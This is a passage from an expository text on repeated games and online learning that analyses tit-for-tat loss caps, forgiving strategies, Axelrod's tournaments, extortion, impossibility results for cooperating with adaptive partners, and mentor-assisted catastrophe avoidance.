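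The √T rate is consistent with the n^(2/3) lower bound because that bound allows payoffs to change arbitrarily over time. Arora's agent starts with a class of models that contains the true one, can use its observations to tell the models apart, and faces a counterpart whose response changes only slightly when the agent's strategy does. An exploiter that behaves well for a long time and then changes its rule violates the assumption that makes the faster rate possible.

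## How much does a forgiving reciprocal strategy lose to a defector?

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can cap its total loss at a single point by playing *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the counterpart's previous move. The agent doesn't need to model the counterpart or know how long the game will last.

### The one-point cap

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual defection earns the agent 1 point a round, which is also its security value. Mutual cooperation earns 2 points more than that, and defecting against a cooperator earns 4 more. The agent falls below its security value, by 1 point, only when it cooperates and the counterpart defects.

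After such a round, a tit-for-tat player defects until the counterpart cooperates. When the counterpart does cooperate, the agent is still defecting, so it earns 5. Between any two rounds that cost the agent a point, there is therefore at least one that gains it 4. If m rounds cost it a point, with m at least 1, its total over n rounds is at least

n − m + 4(m − 1) = n + 3m − 4.

The agent's total payoff is lowest at m = 1, where it equals n − 1. A constant defector holds the agent to exactly that total by taking one point in round 1 and nothing afterwards. This bound holds for actual payoffs as well as expected ones, even if the counterpart knows the agent's rule. Over 1,000 rounds of the same game, Safe Policy Selection caps the loss at about 7.5 points and Hedge caps it at 93, although both methods also work in games where copying would be useless.

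The proof depends on the payoffs, because the loss is capped only if the highest and lowest payoffs add up to at least twice the payoff for mutual defection. Suppose cooperating with a defector paid −10 instead of 0. A counterpart that alternated between defection and cooperation would then leave a tit-for-tat player with −10 + 5 = −5 points every two rounds, compared with 2 from mutual defection. The counterpart would do just as badly, but the tit-for-tat player's loss would grow without limit.

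Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, prove a different bound, on the gap between the two players' total payoffs. In any symmetric two-player game with two actions, no counterpart can finish ahead of a tit-for-tat player by more than the largest gap possible in one round, which is 5 points here. In symmetric two-player games with more actions, the bound holds only if the game is an *exact potential game*, meaning that each action has a score and the counterpart's payoff lead in a round is the score of its action minus the score of the agent's. Because the agent always repeats the counterpart's previous action, all the scores cancel over the whole game except those of the counterpart's last action and the agent's first.

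Rock-paper-scissors is not a game of this kind. Against an agent that copies its counterpart's last move, the counterpart can win every round by playing paper after rock, scissors after paper and rock after scissors.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same cancellation means that a tit-for-tat agent that opens with cooperation can never finish ahead of its counterpart. *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (2021) describes tit-for-tat as unbeatable but also unable to win. The agent does well only by getting its counterparts to cooperate.

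### The cost of the first cooperative move

An agent that may risk only the gifts it has received must defect first, so if two such agents meet, neither ever receives a gift and both defect throughout. To avoid risking one point, each earns 1,000 points over 1,000 rounds instead of the 3,000 it would have earned from steady cooperation.

Only one player has to risk cooperating first. If one plays tit-for-tat, its opening move lets the other cooperate in round 2, and both can cooperate from round 3. The tit-for-tat player earns 0 in round 1 and 5 in round 2, so it loses nothing relative to mutual defection.

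Opening with cooperation is worthwhile even if the agent thinks a willing partner is unlikely. A tit-for-tat player finishes 2n − 1 points above mutual defection against the partner just described, and 1 point below it against a constant defector. Opening with cooperation therefore has a higher expected score than defecting throughout if the chance of meeting the willing partner is above 1/(2n), which is 1 in 20 for a ten-round game and 1 in 2,000 for a thousand-round game.

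An agent that must keep its expected loss below one point can cooperate in round 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise defect until the counterpart cooperates. Its expected loss to a constant defector is then 0.1 points, but two agents that both use this strategy will start cooperating far less often.

### How one mistake starts a feud

Tit-for-tat is much less effective between two willing partners that sometimes make mistakes. Suppose both are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round, the other retaliates, while the first cooperates because it copies its partner's previous move. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The same alternation starts if a partner deliberately defects in round 1 and then copies the agent.

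Another mistake ends the alternation, but it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation. From either of those, a further mistake starts the alternation again. In the long run, the players spend half their time alternating and a quarter in each of the other two patterns, so each earns

½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25 points a round.

In the long run, the two players earn the same average as they would by tossing coins, however rare their mistakes are, as long as they make some. Rarer mistakes only delay the decline. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average.

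*Tit-for-tat or Win-stay, Lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) lists this inability to correct mistakes as one of tit-for-tat's two weaknesses. The usual remedy is *forgiveness*, which means cooperating after a defection when plain tit-for-tat would defect.

### Ways to recover from a mistake

**Generous tit-for-tat** forgives each defection with a fixed probability g. A higher g ends cycles of retaliation sooner but makes defection more tempting. A counterpart that defects once and then cooperates gains 2 points in the round it defects. In the next round it earns 3 if the agent forgives and 0 if not, so it loses 3(1 − g) on average. The single defection brings no net gain if 2 ≤ 3(1 − g), or g ≤ 1/3. Constant defection earns 5g + (1 − g) = 1 + 4g a round, which exceeds the 3 earned by cooperating only if g is above 1/2. When the game is long and mistakes are rare, 1/3 is therefore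 the highest forgiveness rate that leaves the counterpart no reason to defect.

Contrite tit-for-tat tracks who is at fault. A player that defects without provocation loses its good standing until it cooperates again, and in the meantime it accepts retaliation without defecting in response.

**Tit-for-two-tats** defects only after two defections in a row.

**Win-stay lose-shift**, or Pavlov, repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 and switches otherwise. If one of two such players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

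Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, looked for a deterministic rule that recovers from mistakes, cannot be exploited repeatedly, and takes advantage of unconditional cooperators. They included the third condition because a population using the rule could otherwise drift towards unconditional cooperation, which would let defectors in. No rule that remembers one round met all three conditions. Of the 65,536 rules that remember two rounds, four did, and Yi and colleagues chose the one that also recovers when both players err at once.

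An agent using one forgiving reciprocal strategy plays tit-for-tat until it notices its own mistake. It then does the opposite of the counterpart's last move until both cooperate again or the counterpart defects twice in a row while the agent cooperates.

The table compares the strategies, assuming that each starts by cooperating and that no further mistakes occur.

| Strategy | Two copies after one mistaken defection | Loss to a constant defector over 1,000 rounds |
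|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Endless alternating retaliation | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | Two retaliations on average | 334 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | One retaliation | 1 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | No retaliation | 2 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | 500 |
| Yi and colleagues' rule | One round of mutual defection, then one retaliation | 1 |

Contrite tit-for-tat looks best, but it works only if both players agree about who was at fault. If the counterpart wrongly believes that the agent defected, its retaliation looks unprovoked to the agent, and the two start retaliating against each other again.

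With these payoffs, tit-for-two-tats loses at most 2 points to any counterpart, because the agent can lose only that much before it retaliates, and the counterpart's next cooperative move more than makes up the loss. But a counterpart that alternates between defection and cooperation never triggers retaliation, and it averages 4 points a round while the agent averages 1.5. The agent loses nothing relative to its security value, yet the counterpart takes most of the gains from cooperation. Yi and colleagues count this kind of imbalance as exploitation.

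Win-stay lose-shift recovers quickly, but the agent tries cooperation again after every round of mutual defection, so a constant defector takes a point every other round. The strategy also depends on both players moving at the same time. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that when players take turns and sometimes err, every stable cooperative strategy with one round of memory must cooperate with some probability after mutual defection. An agent using any such strategy keeps losing to a constant defector for as long as the game lasts.

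### Restoring the cap

A fixed forgiveness rate limits the expected loss per round but not the total. Generous tit-for-tat loses an expected 1 + (n − 1)/3 points to a constant defector over n rounds, or 334 points over 1,000 rounds and 3,334 over 10,000. The defector earns about 2.33 points a round, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The strategy therefore gives a payoff-maximising counterpart a reason to cooperate, but it does not protect the agent from one that defects anyway.

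Forgiving less often slows the loss to a defector but also prolongs feuds. At g = 0.01, the expected loss to a defector over 1,000 rounds is about 11 points, but a feud between two such players lasts about 100 rounds, and each player loses about 50 points.

The agent can restore the cap by limiting how many times it forgives in the whole game. Suppose it plays tit-for-tat but may forgive up to K times, whenever it chooses. Between any two rounds that cost it a point, the agent must have returned to cooperation in one of two ways. Either the counterpart cooperated while the agent was defecting, which gained the agent 4 points, or the agent used one of its K acts of forgiveness. If m rounds cost it a point, at least m − 1 − K rounds therefore gained it 4. The agent's total is lowest when m = K + 1 and no round gained it 4, which leaves it at

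n − (K + 1).

With K = 10, the agent can lose at most 11 points, whether the game lasts 1,000 rounds or a million. This holds even if the counterpart knows when the agent will forgive. The agent can lose up to one more point each time it cooperates by accident or mistakes a defection for cooperation.

In a long game with mistakes, the players eventually run out of forgiveness. Suppose two players each start with K = 10 and each err in 1% of rounds. They make about 20 mistakes in 1,000 rounds, and each mistake uses up one of the two players' acts of forgiveness. After about 1,000 rounds, both are playing plain tit-for-tat, and their average score per round falls towards 2.25. By round 10,000, each has missed out on about 6,750 points from cooperation in order to cap its loss to a defector at 11.

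An agent can avoid this by forgiving more as it gains from cooperation, for example by allowing itself one more act of forgiveness after every 50 rounds of mutual cooperation. It earns 100 points more in those rounds than it would have from mutual defection, and it loses at most 1 point by forgiving once more. Its total still cannot fall more than K + 1 points below n, and the allowance grows faster than mistakes at a rate of 1% use it up. A constant defector never receives this additional forgiveness. A counterpart that cooperates for 5,000 rounds before defecting could take up to 100 extra points, but the agent would already have gained 10,000 from the cooperation.

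### Tournaments and simulated evolution

The best-known evidence for tit-for-tat comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, using the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a random player. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second 63. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both.

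Axelrod ran the second tournament only once, with five games per pairing. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code to run and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions and averaged 2.88 points a round. An entry by Otto Borufsen won another 31%. Players cooperated in 75% of moves, which helped tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues point out that many entrants knew the result of the first tournament and had designed their programs to cooperate with strategies like tit-for-tat.

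When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, cooperation fell to 65% and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. Borufsen's program came tenth. It plays much like tit-for-tat but can break out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the opponent seems random or very uncooperative. In a field of 272 strategies without noise, it came 16th, the highest of the original entries. Machine training produced most of the programs above it. Knight and colleagues caution that the noisy test is not entirely fair, since many entrants would have planned for errors if the rules had included them.

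A strategy's tournament score depends heavily on who else enters. *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that many programs from the second tournament would have beaten tit-for-tat in the first. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) re-analysed data from the first tournament and some newer data, and concluded that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the exact payoffs. The tournaments are good evidence that an agent loses little by using the one-point cap among mostly cooperative strangers who make no mistakes, but not that tit-for-tat is the best strategy in general.

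Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund instead simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. They started with random mixtures of strategies that cooperated with various probabilities depending on the opponent's last move, and generous tit-for-tat eventually took over. According to Discover, it needed help from less generous strategies, which later disappeared.

In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund report longer simulations with mutation and a wider range of strategies, in which win-stay lose-shift did unexpectedly well. This is partly because a win-stay lose-shift player that accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator earns a payoff of 5 and keeps defecting, which stops unconditional cooperators from spreading and making room for defectors.

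These simulations reward strategies for their average payoff in a changing population, so a strategy that loses half a point a round to a constant defector can succeed if few defectors are left. An agent facing one unknown counterpart can't assume that defectors are rare.

### People playing with noise

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how 384 participants at Harvard handled mistakes in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, so it lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players knew when it had reversed their own moves but not when it had reversed their partner's. A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained between 3 and 8, depending on the treatment.

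When the benefit was at least twice the cost, participants kept cooperating after their partner's first defection 63% to 67% of the time. With the highest benefit and no noise, they did so only 42% of the time. Many said they had assumed the first defection was an error. Fudenberg and colleagues also estimated which strategies people used, and found no sign of win-stay lose-shift in the main treatments. They calculated what each strategy would have earned per game against the estimated mix of players.

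| Strategy | Benefit 1.5 times the cost | Benefit 4 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 21.04 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 29.67 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0.72 | 25.36 |
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 28.13 |

When cooperation brought small gains, an estimated 43% of participants either always defected or defected first and then played tit-for-tat, and the more forgiving strategies earned less. When the gains were large, 23% always defected, yet tit-for-two-tats earned more than any other strategy in use. How forgiving an agent should be therefore depends on both how much it can gain from cooperation and how many defectors it expects to meet.

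Tit-for-two-tats could still be exploited. With the highest benefit, a player could have earned slightly more, 29.73, by defecting in the first round and playing tit-for-two-tats after that, but hardly anyone did. Against counterparts that look for ways to exploit it, tit-for-two-tats might have lost its advantage. The games were also too short for a fixed forgiveness rate to cause large losses. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, generous tit-for-tat loses only about 3.3 points to a constant defector over eight rounds.

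The experiment's main result appears reliable. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's replication atlas, lists one replication, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, as successful.

### Extortion

A counterpart can also take advantage of a cooperative agent without defecting all the time. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described *zero-determinant strategies*, with which one player can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run average payoffs. An *extortionate* strategy of this kind makes the player's own gains over mutual defection a chosen multiple of the other's. With a multiple of 3,

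extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (agent's average − 1).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the extortioner can always keep its gain three times as large as the agent's by cooperating with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone and 7/26 after defecting alone, and never cooperating after mutual defection. The agent then earns more by cooperating more, but so does the extortioner.

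| Agent's strategy | Agent's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 1.54 | 2.62 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |

None of these strategies leaves the agent below its security value on average. The extortioner takes a share of the surplus that cooperation creates, as does a counterpart that steers a no-regret learner. Against the extortioner, tit-for-tat holds both players to an average payoff of 1, because it forces their average payoffs to be equal and only mutual defection satisfies both that rule and the extortioner's.

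The agent therefore earns more by giving in than by retaliating, unless retaliation makes the extortioner change its strategy. An extortioner that is trying to earn more has a reason to change, because it also earns only 1 against tit-for-tat. One that follows a fixed program will never change, so retaliating against it only lowers the agent's score.

Extortion does badly in evolving populations, partly because two extortioners hold each other to 1 point a round. Related *generous* strategies do much better. A player using one falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff by a multiple of the other player's shortfall, so it takes most of the loss when cooperation breaks down. Knight and colleagues added zero-determinant and other strategies to Axelrod's second tournament. A generous strategy with a multiple of 2 came first with 2.83 points a round, and generous tit-for-tat came third and plain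 tit-for-tat fourth with 2.81. The winner's total loss has no cap, because its payoff rule implies that it loses 2/9 of a point a round to a constant defector.

A learner can also try to change its counterpart's incentives. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues simulated pairs of learners that adjusted their strategies in small steps. When each learner adjusted only to raise its own payoff, about 6% of 100,000 runs ended in mutual cooperation.

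McAvoy and colleagues then replaced one of the selfish learners with a learner that tried to raise the pair's total payoff when the two were earning similar amounts, and to narrow the gap when they were not. Most runs then ended in mutual cooperation, even though the other learner was still selfish. Starting from mutual defection, the new learner first cooperated occasionally, which lowered its own payoff, then adopted a strategy that made cooperation the selfish learner's best response. But it had to know what each strategy it considered would earn against the counterpart's current one, which an agent usually cannot know about a stranger.

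## What if a single test cannot be undone?

An agent that risks only the gifts it has received opens the prisoner's dilemma by defecting. If its counterpart plays tit-for-tat, both still cooperate from round 3. But a counterpart playing *grim trigger* cooperates only until the other player defects once, then defects forever, so the two never cooperate in the same round. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent can then earn at most 5 + 999 = 1,004 points, while constant cooperation would have earned 3,000.

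The agent stayed within its loss limit, but its first move was a test it could run only once. McCracken and Bowling's warning about actions with lasting effects therefore applies to lasting changes in the counterpart as well as in the world.

### Partners that punish opposite mistakes

Cooperating first would have solved the problem with grim trigger, but some games have no safe first move. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, by Robert Loftin and Frans Oliehoek, gives this example:

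| Agent's payoff | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y | Partner plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent plays B | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays X as long as the agent plays A, but switches to Z for good if the agent ever plays B. Another plays Y as long as the agent plays B, but switches to Z for good if the agent ever plays A. An agent that knew which partner it had could earn 2 a round from either.

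Suppose the agent doesn't know which partner it has, and opens with A with probability p. Its long-run average is at most 1 + p with the partner that rewards A and 2 − p with the partner that rewards B. These add up to 3, so the highest average it can guarantee against both is 1.5. It achieves this by tossing a coin to choose between A and B and sticking with the result. The partner's first move, X or Y, reveals which partner it is, but an agent that has guessed wrong can't use the information, because Z pays 1 whatever the agent does.

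Other counterparts give no clue. De Farias and Megiddo's *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* describes one in matching pennies, a game in which each player shows heads or tails and the agent wins a point if the coins differ and loses one if they match. The opponent plays at random for a fixed number of rounds, say ten. If the agent's ten choices match a secret sequence, the opponent then plays tails forever, and the agent can win every round by playing heads. Otherwise the opponent keeps playing at random. The agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of playing the secret sequence, and nothing it sees in those ten rounds improves its odds.

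A wrong guess matters less if the agent can find another partner. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2024) studies games in which either player can end a partnership at any time and find a new partner in a larger pool. Suppose half the partners in such a pool reward A and half reward B. An agent that always opens with A, and leaves any partner that rewards B, wastes one round on average before it finds a suitable partner, so it earns about 1,998 points over 1,000 rounds. But partners can leave too, and *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) notes that a partner's safe response to an AI agent may be to stop dealing with it permanently.

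### A partner that always allows recovery

An agent might hope to do better if its partner never holds a grudge. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner *open-ended* if committing to any given fixed choice earns the agent the same long-run average payoff for that choice, no matter when it commits or what happened before. Grim trigger players are not open-ended.

Loftin and Oliehoek prove that even this is not enough. For every N of at least 3, there is a game with N actions and payoffs between 0 and 1 in which any learning algorithm meets some open-ended partner against which its long-run average falls short of the best fixed action's by at least

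½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²,

where δ can be as small as one likes. The shortfall is at least about 0.06 a round with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

The proof uses a coordination game in which the agent earns 1 if both players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Suppose first that the agent never stops experimenting. The partner knows the agent's algorithm, so whenever the agent switches to a new action, the partner works out how soon it will almost certainly switch again. If that is within 50 rounds, the partner plays at random for 50 rounds and would start matching the agent's action in round 51. By then the agent has switched, having seen only random play. If the agent tests its next action for 500 rounds, the partner plays at random for 500.

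The partner is open-ended because an agent that committed permanently to any action would eventually earn 1 per round. But an agent that keeps experimenting averages only about 1/N. The partner also halves the chance of error it allows at each switch, so the total chance that the agent ever outlasts it stays small.

An agent that eventually stops experimenting fails in a different way. Against random play, it will almost certainly have settled on an action by some round, say round 10,000. If there are N actions, at least one of them has a probability of 1/N or less of being the one it settles on. Suppose the partner plays at random until round 10,000 and then matches only that action. With ten actions, the agent earns at most about 0.2 a round on average, when it could have earned 1.

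Some algorithms decide at random whether to settle. For these, Loftin and Oliehoek choose whichever kind of partner does more damage, which is why the general shortfall is smaller than it is for an algorithm that always settles or one that never does.

The theorem describes a worst case that an agent is unlikely to meet. The partner must know the agent's algorithm, and if that algorithm settles only some of the time, the partner's moves may be uncomputable. It is not known whether a computable algorithm could succeed against every computable open-ended partner. The partner also has little motive to play this way, since in a game where both players earn the same, it loses as much as the agent does.

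A milder form of the problem arises with ordinary learners. Suppose the partner in the game with A and B shares the agent's payoffs and uses fictitious play, so it responds to how often the agent has played each action. If the agent plays A for 100 rounds and then tries B for 50, it earns nothing during the test, because the partner has still seen A more often. If the agent had continued with B past 100 rounds, it would have earned 2 a round. After a million rounds of A, it would have to play B for a million rounds to reach that point.

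### The surplus is at risk, but not the security value

These failures cost the agent the gains from cooperation without pushing its long-run average below the security value.

| Game | Security value | Agent's long-run average | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B with grim partners | 1 | 1.5 on average (1 after a wrong guess) | 2 |
| Ten-action coordination, agent keeps experimenting | 0.1 | About 0.1 | 1 |

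The agent in the coordination game loses almost nothing relative to the security value. But its policy regret, which accounts for how the partner would have reacted to other choices, is about 0.9 per round.

Loss caps such as Safe Policy Selection's hold whatever the counterpart's reasons for its moves, so they still hold against a partner that never forgives, provided the stage game stays the same. A guarantee of cooperation needs an assumption about the counterpart, because whether it cooperates depends on those reasons.

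Loftin and Oliehoek also consider a lower standard, *open-ended regret*, which compares the agent's payoff with what a fixed choice could still earn after the worst possible start. By this standard, an agent that has triggered a grim partner has no regret if it earns 1 a round, because it can no longer earn more. But the impossibility theorem still applies, since an open-ended partner offers the same long-run payoff after any start.

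### Partners whose reactions settle in time

De Farias and Megiddo assume that the counterpart is *flexible*, meaning that if the agent follows a strategy for s rounds, its average payoff comes within c/sʳ of a fixed long-run value in expectation. The constants c and r do not depend on what happened earlier, and r is above 1/4. The agent can therefore find out in a bounded time what a strategy is worth, even after a bad start.

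Their Strategic Experts Algorithm chooses among a set of strategies, called experts, in phases:

1. In phase i, pick an expert at random with probability 1/i. Otherwise, pick the one with the highest average payoff so far.
2. Follow that expert for one round the first time it is picked, two rounds the second time, three the third time, and so on.
3. Update its average with the payoffs the agent actually received.

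Like blocking, the longer phases let the agent see how the counterpart reacts, but the agent doesn't need to know how long the counterpart's memory is. Against tit-for-tat with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, "always cooperate" earns more than "always defect" in any phase of four rounds or more.

De Farias and Megiddo prove that against a flexible counterpart, the agent's long-run average is at least as high as the best expert's would have been. They also prove, without any assumption about the counterpart, that in the long run the agent does at least as well as each expert did in the rounds when the agent followed it. If one expert plays a maximin strategy, the agent's long-run average therefore cannot be below the security value, even if the counterpart is not flexible and cooperation fails. A later paper, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (Farias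 and Megiddo, 2004), generalises the method and also gives a long-run guarantee.

Flexibility covers tit-for-tat and many counterparts that gradually forget the past. It excludes grim trigger and fictitious play, the latter because the time needed to change a fictitious player's mind keeps growing. According to Loftin and Oliehoek, a related algorithm by Poland and Hutter allows that time to grow, but more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played, which is only about 32 after a million rounds.

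A counterpart with a short memory can still be inflexible. Liu and colleagues point out that a player can use its own recent moves to carry information about the distant past. For instance, a grim trigger player needs to remember only the last round. It cooperates if both players cooperated in that round and defects otherwise, so its own defections keep the punishment going. The policy-regret bound for blocking avoids this problem by assuming that the counterpart remembers only the agent's moves.

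### Partners from a cooperative population

*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) makes assumptions about the population that partners come from, rather than about how quickly those partners react. Each member must, with high probability, have low external regret against any partner. Any two members must also do about as well together as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. Loftin and colleagues call such a population *socially intelligent*. Its members do not reveal their private payoffs in advance.

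For example, members might use their first k moves as a handshake to signal what they want, then play an agreed equilibrium. A member switches to Hedge for the rest of the game if the handshake fails or its regret grows too large. A bad start therefore leads to self-interested learning instead of permanent punishment.

A stranger can still fail to cooperate with such a population because it doesn't know the handshake. In this example, two players with two actions each can produce 4ᵏ opening sequences of length k. If all are equally likely, the agent must have seen about 918 of the 1,024 sequences of length five to keep its chance of failure at 10%. For handshakes of length ten, it must have seen about 944,000 of roughly 1.05 million.

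The agent can learn the handshake by watching members play each other, so it doesn't have to risk its own first move. Loftin and colleagues propose that the agent imitate a member only until the pair's average play is close to a good equilibrium. The agent then commits to a fixed mixed strategy, chosen so that the partner's best response gives the partner about as much as it has been getting. A partner with low regret will either keep playing as before or switch to something better for itself.

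The number of games the agent must watch depends on the length of the imitation phase, not the length of the whole game, but it is still large. With two actions, two possible sets of preferences and five rounds of imitation, the agent must watch about 36 million games before the imitation error in the bound falls below 0.1. Imitating a member for 100 rounds would require watching more than 10⁶⁰ games.

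The assumption rules out partners that punish for ever. The guarantee protects the partner more than the agent, because it limits *altruistic regret*, the shortfall in the partner's payoff. Loftin and colleagues expect the agent to do well too in practical tasks, but they don't prove it. The guarantee also doesn't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where the only equilibrium is mutual defection. It is most useful when the players mainly need to agree on one of several good solutions.

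### Small average regret and large disasters

Until now the stage game has stayed the same, so the agent could always fall back on its security value. A copied key, a leaked secret or a fatal accident removes that option. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) call any such irreparable harm a catastrophe and argue that ordinary regret guarantees implicitly assume it cannot happen.

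An agent might run an extra 1/√n risk of catastrophe in each of n rounds, compared with a perfectly safe strategy. Its average regret shrinks to zero as n grows, so it satisfies the usual standard. But it avoids catastrophe only if it survives every round, and the probability of that is the product of its probabilities of surviving each one.

| Extra risk in each round | Chance of no catastrophe in 100 rounds | Chance in 10,000 rounds |
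|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 1/n | 37% | 37% |
| 1/n^1.5 | 90% | 99% |

The average risk goes to zero in every row, but the agent becomes safe in the long run only in the last row. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not just the average, to shrink to zero.

Another problem is that regret often compares the agent with alternatives only in the situations the agent reached. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Once the agent is in Hell, every action earns the same reward, so its play is optimal by any standard based only on what happens next.

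No learning rule can solve this problem through trial and error. The agent can't ignore an untried action, which might lead to Heaven, and it can't safely try it either.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a *mentor*, who shows what they would do in the agent's current situation. The agent can then learn about an action without the risk of trying it. For instance, an agent facing one of the two grim partners could ask someone who had dealt with that partner before.

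The agent must also be able to apply the advice to other situations, or it would have to ask every time. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. They describe each situation as a point in space and assume that following the mentor's advice from a nearby point adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two points, where L is a constant. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably applies to a similar 3.1 mm spot.

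Even so, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections on a line of length 1, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and the agent makes about 450,000 of them. The mentor is perfectly safe, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 80,000.

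The agent can do much better if the mentor's strategy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning. The 2024 algorithm then combines two safeguards:

- It runs a form of Hedge over candidate strategies and asks the mentor at random from time to time to check them. This keeps the number of mistakes low.
- Before taking an action, it checks whether the mentor has taken the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. If not, it asks. This keeps the cost of each mistake low.

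As the number of rounds n grows, the algorithm may make more mistakes, but each adds less risk, so the total added risk shrinks to zero. In the 2025 version, if there are a million rounds and each situation is described by a single number, the agent asks for advice whenever the nearest relevant advice is more than 0.001 away. It makes about 32 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and each adds a risk of at most 0.001 × L.

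### The price in questions

The share of rounds in which the agent must ask eventually falls to zero, but it can stay high for a long time. If D numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as n^((4D+1)/(4D+2)) for the 2024 algorithm and n^((2D+1)/(2D+2)) for the 2025 version. The table applies these rates to a million rounds, again leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

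| Numbers describing a situation | Questions, 2024 algorithm | Questions, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 373,000 | 178,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |

The 2025 version asks fewer questions, but its regret bound shrinks slightly more slowly. These are upper bounds, and an agent that keeps meeting similar situations may need far fewer questions. The protection takes time to become meaningful, however. When each situation is described by ten numbers, the main term of the 2024 regret bound, n^(−1/21) × ln n, takes about 10⁶⁷ rounds to fall below 0.1.

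An agent could avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing, so the 2025 paper's main theorem also covers reward. In a world with infinitely many situations, irreversible actions and no resets, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor for help goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that has entered Hell can't count as successful. Earlier results of this kind, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy, required a finite number of situations so that the agent could eventually ask about each one.

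All these guarantees measure the agent's performance against its mentor's. If an exploiter behaves exactly like a reliable partner until it strikes, a mentor who would have trusted it will advise the agent to trust it too, and the agent can then suffer an irreparable loss with zero regret.

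## What if exploiters wait for high stakes or return under new names?

A clean record helps an agent tell exploiters from reliable partners only if the two behave differently during the rounds it has observed. An agent might start out thinking a new counterpart is equally likely to be either. If exploiters defect at random in 10% of rounds, 50 rounds of unbroken cooperation lower the chance that this one is an exploiter to about 0.5%. But if exploiters always wait until round 100 to defect, the chance is still 50% after those 50 rounds.

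When every round has the same stakes, an exploiter who waits does the agent little harm. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates with an exploiter for 99 rounds earns 198 points more than it would have from mutual defection, and it loses only 1 of those points if the exploiter defects in round 100. Waiting becomes dangerous when the exploiter's good record leads the agent to risk more.

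The *stake* of a round, s, is a number that multiplies every payoff. Compared with mutual defection at the same stake, each player gains 2s when both cooperate. When the exploiter betrays the agent, the agent loses s and the exploiter gains 4s.

### Building trust in order to use it once

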